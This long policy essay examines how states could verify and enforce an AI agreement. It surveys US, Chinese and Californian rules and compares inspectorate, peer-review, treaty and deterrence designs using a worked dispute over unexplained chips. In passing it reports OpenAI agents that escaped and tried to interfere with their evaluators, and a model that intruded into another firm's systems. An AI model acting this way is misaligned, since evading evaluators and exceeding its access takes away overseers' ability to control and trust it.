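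Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already voluntarily submitted models to the Commerce Department's testing centre. Meta had not, and Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, described the White House pressing it to join in June. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then withheld the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Some secrecy about the test questions is sensible, but if the procedure is also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed it.

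The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September goes further than the June order. Mascellino describes its four layers: controls on the model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The third layer is verification. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty.

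Voluntary arrangements can become more binding over time. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observes that the June order is voluntary in form but builds substantial institutions. In *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (2026), an article in a Chinese military newspaper, Wang Daning similarly expects that once a certification standard exists, companies will feel forced to prove that they meet it. This is plausible, because a government that buys a lot of software can make a test compulsory in practice by requiring it in its contracts.

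### China checks first, but for other things

China, unlike the United States, has a compulsory check before launch. Under the Interim Measures, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Officials have also tested models by asking them questions before approving them. Regulators can inspect a provider, which must then explain its training data and how its algorithm works.

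Most of this effort concerns models' outputs. A technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024 specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. Most of the risks it lists concern content, such as political or discriminatory material and violations of individuals' rights. The Interim Measures exclude research and development of systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train and use a dangerous model internally without going through the launch procedure.

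Since January 2026, China's amended Cybersecurity Law has called for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, which gives regulators a basis for going further. China would find it easier than the United States to add a test for biological risks to its approval process, because it already has the office, the filing requirement and the power to suspend a service. Outsiders may find the result hard to trust, however, because few of the records are public and courts seldom restrain the regulator.

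### What California can verify

The best argument for California's approach is that nobody yet knows what a good rule would be. *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026, calls this an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

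In practice, the "trust" half of "trust but verify" is further along than the verification half. California can check whether a developer has a framework, included the required parts and revised it on time. It can also use whistleblower reports or an investigation by the Attorney General to check whether the developer followed the framework. It has no permanent inspectors and no general right to test a model, so it would probably learn of an honest mistake from someone else.

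The Carnegie report acknowledges that SB 53 must be followed by further work. It recommends that California strengthen the network of people able to evaluate models, make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies decisions that officials must make early, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incoming incident reports. Sorting matters because an office with four people to read 500 reports may take weeks to reach the one that another country needed to hear about the same day.

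A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a judge or Congress overrides it.

### Why B should read A's statute book

A government cannot reliably promise other countries that its developers will follow an agreement if it cannot legally require them to do so. If the United States signed clause 2 today, no federal law would require developers to submit to the tests, and the June order offers only a voluntary procedure. California could fine a developer for ignoring its own framework, but the Constitution bars individual states from making treaties.

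The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that opened private chemical plants to inspectors until October 1998, and inspections of those plants began only in 2000. An AI agreement with a similar three-year gap between ratification and inspection would have missed several generations of models. B should therefore ask to see A's implementing law before the agreement takes effect, or make the start date depend on it.

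Domestic records are also the first evidence A can offer. If A already collects notices of training runs, test logs and incident reports for its own purposes, B can compare them with satellite images, chip sales and its own intelligence. Records that A's officials gathered for years before any dispute are harder to invent than a file assembled for B's visit. They don't prove compliance, because a government can falsify its own archive, but each extra record makes it harder to keep a false account consistent.

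Foreign governments already receive some of this evidence. An American company that offers a frontier model in Europe must report on it to the European Commission, so European officials may know more about some American models than Congress does. B could likewise demand test results from any developer that wants to sell in its market, but it would learn nothing this way about models that A's developers use or sell only in A.

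### When the state is the developer

All of this assumes that the regulator and the developer want different things, which is usually untrue of a military laboratory and its own government. The four questions then have odd answers, since the defence ministry is accountable to itself, the evidence is secret, and the minister decides the consequences.

AI laws mostly do not cover military and national security uses. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. China's Interim Measures cover services to the public, so they do not apply to a military model. Even the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

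The June order makes the overlap visible to other countries. The NSA judges how dangerous a model's cyber abilities are, and it also hacks foreign networks. If a test finds that a model is unusually good at hacking, a regulator would take the result as a warning, but a spy agency would also see a model it could use. Wang sees the arrangement as the start of an "AI military-industrial complex" that keeps frontier models in the government's hands. That interpretation is hostile, but A and B would each have to expect it from the other.

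A state can set up a government body that is partly independent of the projects it reviews. Since 1988 the United States has had a Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members review safety at nuclear weapons sites that the civilian regulator does not cover. The board can only make recommendations, but the energy secretary must respond to them. A similar board with security clearances could check whether a military AI project ran its tests and kept its logs. It would be more useful to A's legislature than to B, because A would choose the members and could classify what they found. For military projects, B would need the chip counts and data centre checks that do not depend on A's officials.

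### Proposals for a federal law

Dario Amodei had already written in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), that transparency laws were not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now outlines a federal law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
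2. Government agencies or testers they license would have to test frontier models for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
3. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
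5. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element would make the most difference to other states. It replaces disclosure with compulsory verification and adds the power to stop a release, which is the consequence clause 2 needs. It also applies to training and internal use, so it would cover models that never go on sale. The fifth element is the least developed because it depends on measuring capabilities well enough to regulate their growth.

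Anthropic has started doing some of this on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that could improve future models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow. Amodei suggests that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days. A developer that made four such models a year would wait a total of 56 days with a 14-day period, and almost the whole year with a 90-day period. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

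Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the law can constrain how developers build and deploy models in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. This approach is attractive because a court can decide whether a company followed a required step, but would struggle to decide whether a model is safe. The logs that satisfy a domestic auditor could later serve B as well. Like the original clause 2, though, a rule about process is incomplete unless it also requires a particular test result.

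A federal law will be hard to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have called AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they passed. California may act first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes how SB 27 would limit the share of computing that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models in research. The bill would put parts of Amodei's plan into state law, but California has no power to make treaties.

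### Capture, China and the laws that already exist

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) finds that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period, so a law requiring both would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. A licence to test models could also become a valuable privilege for a few firms with government connections.

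Amodei acknowledges that advocating regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture before. Examining who holds power under each arrangement answers the accusation better than citing good intentions. The November plan would let officials block Anthropic's own training runs. Under the September accord, the companies meet to write the standards their auditors will apply to them, which is closer to capture in the usual sense. Legislators can use a revenue threshold to spare small developers, and can take the tests from a public body instead of from the companies.

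The shortage of independent experts is harder to fix through legislation. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge and are not evidence that the report was biased, but they mean that regulators will often be questioning former colleagues or future employers.

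Another fear is that American rules would hand the lead to China. Amodei proposes combining them with strong export controls on chips, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better protection of weights, and action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. These measures could preserve the American lead long enough to allow some delay. They would also make Beijing less inclined to sign anything, which is a real drawback for an agreement like the one between A and B. The fear applies less to rules on testing or incident reports, which take days or weeks, than to a cap on the pace of the whole industry. Chinese developers already go through a government check before launch and have kept releasing models.

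Others doubt that new law is necessary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing of the accord. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws, including those against computer fraud, when people use AI to break them. Victims can also sue, and the prospect of large damages may make developers more careful than any filing requirement would.

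Existing law works best where somebody meant to do harm or a victim can prove negligence. The main federal hacking offence requires intentional access, and in the intrusions of mid-2026 no employee seems to have intended the model to enter another company's systems. A victim who sues needs logs that the developer controls and may not have kept. A lawsuit also comes after the damage, whereas clause 2 depends on someone having the power to hold back a model's release.

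## Proposals for accountability between states

No court or regulator could order both state A and state B to hold back a model, so their agreement has to specify who decides whether one of them has broken it and what happens if one has.

The published designs differ most in how they handle a state's refusal to explain itself. Suppose state B checks a declared site in state A with 32,000 H100s and can account for only 60 per cent of the chips' time. A says the rest is military work and refuses to say more. The unexplained time is equivalent to running 12,800 chips full-time, enough to finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about 23 days. A might be using it to plan army supplies or to train an undeclared model.

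| Design | Who joins | Who inspects | Who decides that there is a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Any state that wants to trade with members | An international organisation, which examines each state's regulator | The organisation | Members refuse some imports from the state and may withhold chips |
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Parties to a treaty | International staff | A board of member states | Referral to the UN Security Council |
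| Peer review like that of the Financial Action Task Force | A small group at first, then most states | Experts from other members | All members together | A public listing, to which markets react |
| Two-power deal with a trade threat | The United States and China | Each side, perhaps with outside help | Each side for itself | Trade restrictions |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | An international technical body | An executive council, though members may also act themselves | Measures from sanctions up to force |
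| Deterrence without a treaty | Nobody | Intelligence agencies | Each rival for itself | Sabotage |

### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. It would examine whether a state's laws, regulator and enforcement met an agreed standard, and each state would remain responsible for its own developers. Members would ban imports from uncertified states if the goods were made using AI, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. These restrictions would give states outside the scheme a commercial reason to join.

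Aviation regulators already use a similar restriction. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new US routes until September 2023. An import ban on AI products would be harder to apply because AI is used in so many products. For example, customs officers would have to decide whether the ban covered a car if an engineer had used an AI model to design its door.

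An uncertified state could also challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review a government's claim that national security justified a trade restriction, but the United States rejects this view. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. The losing side can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

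Trager and colleagues limit this design to civilian AI, so A's claim of military secrecy stops it almost immediately. The organisation could still check whether A's regulator can confirm that the work is military, and withdraw A's certificate if the regulator can't. B would then learn something about A's regulator, but nothing more about the 12,800 chips.

### An inspectorate with a board

The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 states, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The board decides whether to refer a breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

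North Korea challenged this procedure in 1993 with almost the same excuse. In February the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste, and North Korea refused, saying they were military. The IAEA's board gave it a month to comply, then found it in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council only called on North Korea to comply, with China abstaining, and North Korea went on to test its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

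An inspectorate of this kind can therefore reach a decision, because it can treat the refusal itself as the breach. But the board needed about seven weeks, enough time for A to finish two training runs on its unexplained chips. The process then stalls at the Security Council. This is certain if A is the United States or China, because either can veto any penalty.

Nuclear rules also contain an exception that A would like to copy. States that have renounced nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors. They must tell the IAEA how much they are withdrawing but need not reveal classified details. Under an equivalent rule for chips, A could remove 12,800 chips from inspection by announcing the removal.

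The Chemical Weapons Convention handles secrecy better. In a challenge inspection, the host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may cover equipment, lock away papers and switch off screens. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. In an AI agreement, a sealed cluster could rerun random pieces of the military work and report only whether they were training. A would keep its plans secret, although both states would first have to agree on what counts as training.

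### Peer review and a public list

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, rejects the nuclear comparison because private companies build frontier AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Wagman proposes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and whose risk group Wagman used to chair, as the better model. States would agree on broad norms, and panels with members from governments and companies would judge results instead of prescribing technical steps. The incentives would be market access for compliance and rising costs for non-compliance.

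The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and it now has 40 members, including China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* presents this growth as a template for the Hiroshima process, which the G7 also started. About every six years, experts from other FATF members examine a country's laws and how well they work. Countries with serious gaps go on a "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list".

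FATF can't fine anyone, but major banks adjust their risk practices to its findings and so become its unofficial enforcers, according to the FACT Coalition, a group that campaigns for financial transparency. An IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The reviews also affect countries that stay off the lists. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) found that stronger rules reduced trade between countries by 4 per cent on average but raised foreign direct investment by 8 per cent.

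There is less evidence that the system reduces crime. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, calls the compliance regime "proven ineffective". FATF's own contribution to *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit, acknowledges significant gaps in how countries carry out FATF standards.

FATF has also treated great powers gently. The think tank FDD (2019) argued that there was a plausible case for referring China to the process for problem countries because its controls were weak, possibly at the meeting where it took over FATF's presidency. China took over as planned and stayed off the lists. RUSI's *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force* describes how the first meeting under China's presidency opened a review of FATF's own work, including how it evaluates countries. But large states do submit to evaluation. Just Security's *The Financial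 Action Task Force* notes that FATF spent March evaluating the United States, while Washington was leaving many other international bodies.

Peer review like that of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) would be too slow to deal with State A's unexplained chips. FATF's full membership meets three times a year, and in the four months between meetings State A could use the chips to complete five runs of 10^25 operations. Reviewers could record State A's refusal and recommend that its military laboratories keep logs, which might help in a future case. Listing State A would then require the agreement of states that buy chips or AI services from it.

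Banks also have no obvious counterpart in AI. Shankar suggests restricting a country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, but concedes that this would first require considerable agreement within the G7. The threat would be serious for a country that rents its computing abroad, but less so for A, which builds its own models and data centres. Wagman's reason for preferring finance to arms control is also weakest in this case, because the disputed work belongs to a government, not a company.

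### Two powers, or none

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues for using the threat of "throttling" to bring about a deal in which the United States and China both slow down. China's supply of advanced chips is the obvious target. Because a deal between two powers needs no board or plenary meeting, either state could decide within days that the other's explanation of a problem was inadequate and restrict trade. The accused state could decide just as quickly that the problem was invented, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

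B could need some time even to work out its own position. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices involved in frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for evaluating models. China divides the work among at least as many bodies, and none has clear authority to evaluate models either. If B's trade ministry, army and AI institute interpret the evidence differently, A could have to wait while they resolve their disagreement.

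Under MIRI's draft treaty, an international technical body and an executive council would handle the dispute. The treaty bans training above a low compute limit for governments as well as companies, so a state could not excuse such training by calling it military. If the council hesitated, members with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", ranging from measures such as sanctions to force. B would have to judge whether 12,800 silent chips are credible evidence of such an attempt, and a wrong judgement could start a war.

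*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that does not rely on a treaty. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power refrains from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage it. Rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go on to attack power stations or data centres. The paper recommends that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities.

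In the example, B's intelligence agency would see unexplained computing at a military site, and B would have to choose between sabotaging it and waiting. If only one in ten such cases was a real bid for dominance, a policy of always attacking would hit lawful military work nine times out of ten. A would have no agreed way to prove its innocence before the attack. Deterrence also works poorly if nobody has found the project, or if A has already copied the finished weights elsewhere.

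*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that restraint would serve America's own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal power would be extremely damaging. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls mutual sabotage a deeply uneasy balance and prefers a treaty that takes effect only when models come close to posing a global threat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which China threatens war over an American lead and obtains an agreement under which inspectors mostly watch the United States. In that scenario, China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

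### Can a pact work without trust?

In September, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that the two countries can restrain AI without trusting each other. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Each state will hold back only if it is confident that the other is holding back too.
2. Both would lose from certain catastrophes, whatever else they disagree about.
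3. They can agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps must slow or stop when one appears.
4. Checks can make cheating detectable and costly enough for compliance to pay.

The premise about confidence is slightly too strong. A government that thought its own next model might escape would have reason to stop even if its rival continued. Such fears would make a pact easier, so the exception doesn't weaken the argument.

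There is good evidence that the United States and China share some interests. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that aviation safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical measures. But Wagman's list of catastrophes mixes different interests. Neither government wants to lose control of its own models, but each may well want a model that could do catastrophic cyber damage to the other. They may also disagree about how likely a disaster is, even if they agree that it would be terrible.

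The warning signs are the weakest part of the argument. B could detect an unusual rise in A's computing power from outside, but it would need A's internal records to know how much AI research A's models were doing by themselves, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that. Wagman also lists increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations as a warning sign, and says OpenAI's escaped agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Under such a pact, A and B might therefore have had to apply the brake in July 2026 while still arguing over whether one incident was enough. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to define the "genuine security threat" that would trigger pacing, but they have not yet done so. Dong expects states to keep disagreeing about where to place red lines even with good verification.

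A pact needs penalties for cheating that are large enough relative to the gain, and someone willing to impose them. Wagman would rely on a coalition as broad as the G20. That could work if the other members were willing to lose access to the rule-breaker's models and chips, but FATF's treatment of China suggests that they might look for a reason to delay the penalties.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues, contrary to Wagman, that red lines should come only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Iran's experience supports part of this argument. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and Iran then began to breach the limits. Inspectors had verified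 Iran's conduct, but nothing in the deal could make the United States stay. Verification can spare two states from having to trust each other's declarations, but each still has to believe that compliance will bring the promised reward.

### Would China accept second place?

Goldstein and Salib's case for a threat depends on the claim that China will not sign a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Chinese reactions to the American debate are consistent with that claim. Qi's report in the state-run Global Times, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), quotes experts who see the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a recent conversation in which its author told a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union had slowly built up nuclear coordination. The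 counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Some American proposals give grounds for the suspicion. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) states the aim of staying ahead in its title, though it also calls for reciprocal Chinese restraint.

Earlier treaties suggest that states sometimes accept an inferior position temporarily. In 1922 Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 after carrying out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, although neither country has ratified it. Yet China has refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller.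 It is therefore plausible that states would reject a permanently inferior position, but doubtful that they would reject a temporary one that offers something in return.

Suppose state A has 80 units of computing power and state B has 20. A freeze would preserve A's fourfold advantage for as long as it lasted. If instead A gave up 10 units a year and B added 5, both would have 40 after four years. B would not have to accept permanent second place, but A would have to give up its lead, which many American supporters of a slowdown want to keep.

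Incentives could narrow the gap. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib argued that both countries should back a single leading laboratory, so that nobody would be in second place. Their later proposal relies on pressure, and recent experience with pressure is discouraging. According to The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025), in autumn 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and Washington delayed a major expansion of its export controls. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then did not impose sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. B might likewise overlook 12,800 chips to protect a trade agreement.

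Trade can still help enforce an agreement. If each state controls something the other needs, each can punish a breach, which suits a mutual pact better than an ultimatum from one side. But the penalty has to end when the other side complies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a tension in American policy between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, a promise to lift them will give it no reason to comply.

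### What the UN and China's proposed organisation can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, and neither can inspect or punish anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess published research. It is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board, whose brief on verification appeared earlier. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Both bodies' mandates cover only non-military AI.

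The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in May 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states and these other groups. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, says we already have the roadmap for dealing with AI risks. The Dialogue could help states agree on what terms such as "serious incident" mean, and the Panel could explain what evidence distinguishes training from other computing. But if B raised A's unexplained chips there, A could just repeat that they were military.

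China also wants a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, he presented it as a way to coordinate governance and widen access to AI, and did not describe any inspectors or penalties. A Bloomberg column republished by Jewish World Review still describes it as a proposal, says Beijing also backs the two UN initiatives, and quotes Xi as opposing "placing one country's security over that of others". The organisation could train officials and spread standards in countries that Western groups tend to leave out, but the United States would probably not let a body based in Shanghai judge a dispute about an American military data centre.

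In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects China to gain influence in international organisations as the United States dismisses global AI governance, but warns that the organisations themselves may lose influence.

### A procedure for the 23 days

A and B could combine the useful parts of several designs and adapt them to the time available. Once B reported unexplained computing, A would have three days to account for it and another four to provide managed access. The disputed chips would stay switched off in the meantime, except any that A could show were doing urgent defence work. A panel with one member from each state and a neutral chair would then have three days to decide by majority.

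The panel would decide only whether A had accounted for the chips' time in one of the agreed ways, and would not need to determine whether A had trained a forbidden model. It would treat a refusal as a failure to account for the time. Trade penalties written into the agreement would start automatically and end once A let the sealed cluster check the work.

A could ignore all this and keep the chips running. B would then know by the tenth day that A had refused, and would have up to 13 days to respond before a run of 10^25 operations could finish. B would have the full 13 days only if it noticed the computing as soon as it began, so delays from slow meters or monthly audits would use up that time.

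### Vetoes, outsiders, inspectors and spies

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto penalties against itself, and in bodies that decide by consensus, any member can block a decision. Governments have accused Russia of blocking updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates arms exports. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal got around the veto by making the penalty automatic. If a party reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. France, Germany and the UK used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China rejected them as invalid, and even an automatic penalty depends on states to carry it out.

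Smaller states may object that two powers would be making rules for everyone. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the two powers' contest already affects supply chains and countries around the world. But states that host chip factories or make the machines used in them could block a registry of chips by refusing to take part, so A and B would have to bargain with them. Other states have less leverage alone, and Eileen Donahoe, quoted in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, suggests that they pool resources and use their combined markets. The agreement could also give smaller states elected seats on a board, as the IAEA does, and a share of the benefits. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates both help members use nuclear technology and chemistry for peaceful purposes.

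An inspectorate with access to every large data centre could become dangerously powerful, especially if it could order a site to shut down. The IAEA's structure limits this risk. Its director general must be appointed by a two-thirds vote of the board and approved by the full membership, and the agency can report a breach but not punish it. These limits also cause delays, so A and B could let inspectors order a short halt themselves. The panel would have to confirm the halt within days, which would prevent inspectors from keeping a site shut to extract concessions.

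Inspections can also serve as cover for espionage, as Iraq feared. Even exchanging tests has risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that in some areas, learning to test for a dangerous ability is close to learning to build it. Managed access and sealed clusters reduce what an inspector can take away. A state could also have the right to reject individual inspectors it suspects of spying, as IAEA members already do. Iran used this right in September 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, so A and B should limit how many each may reject in a year.
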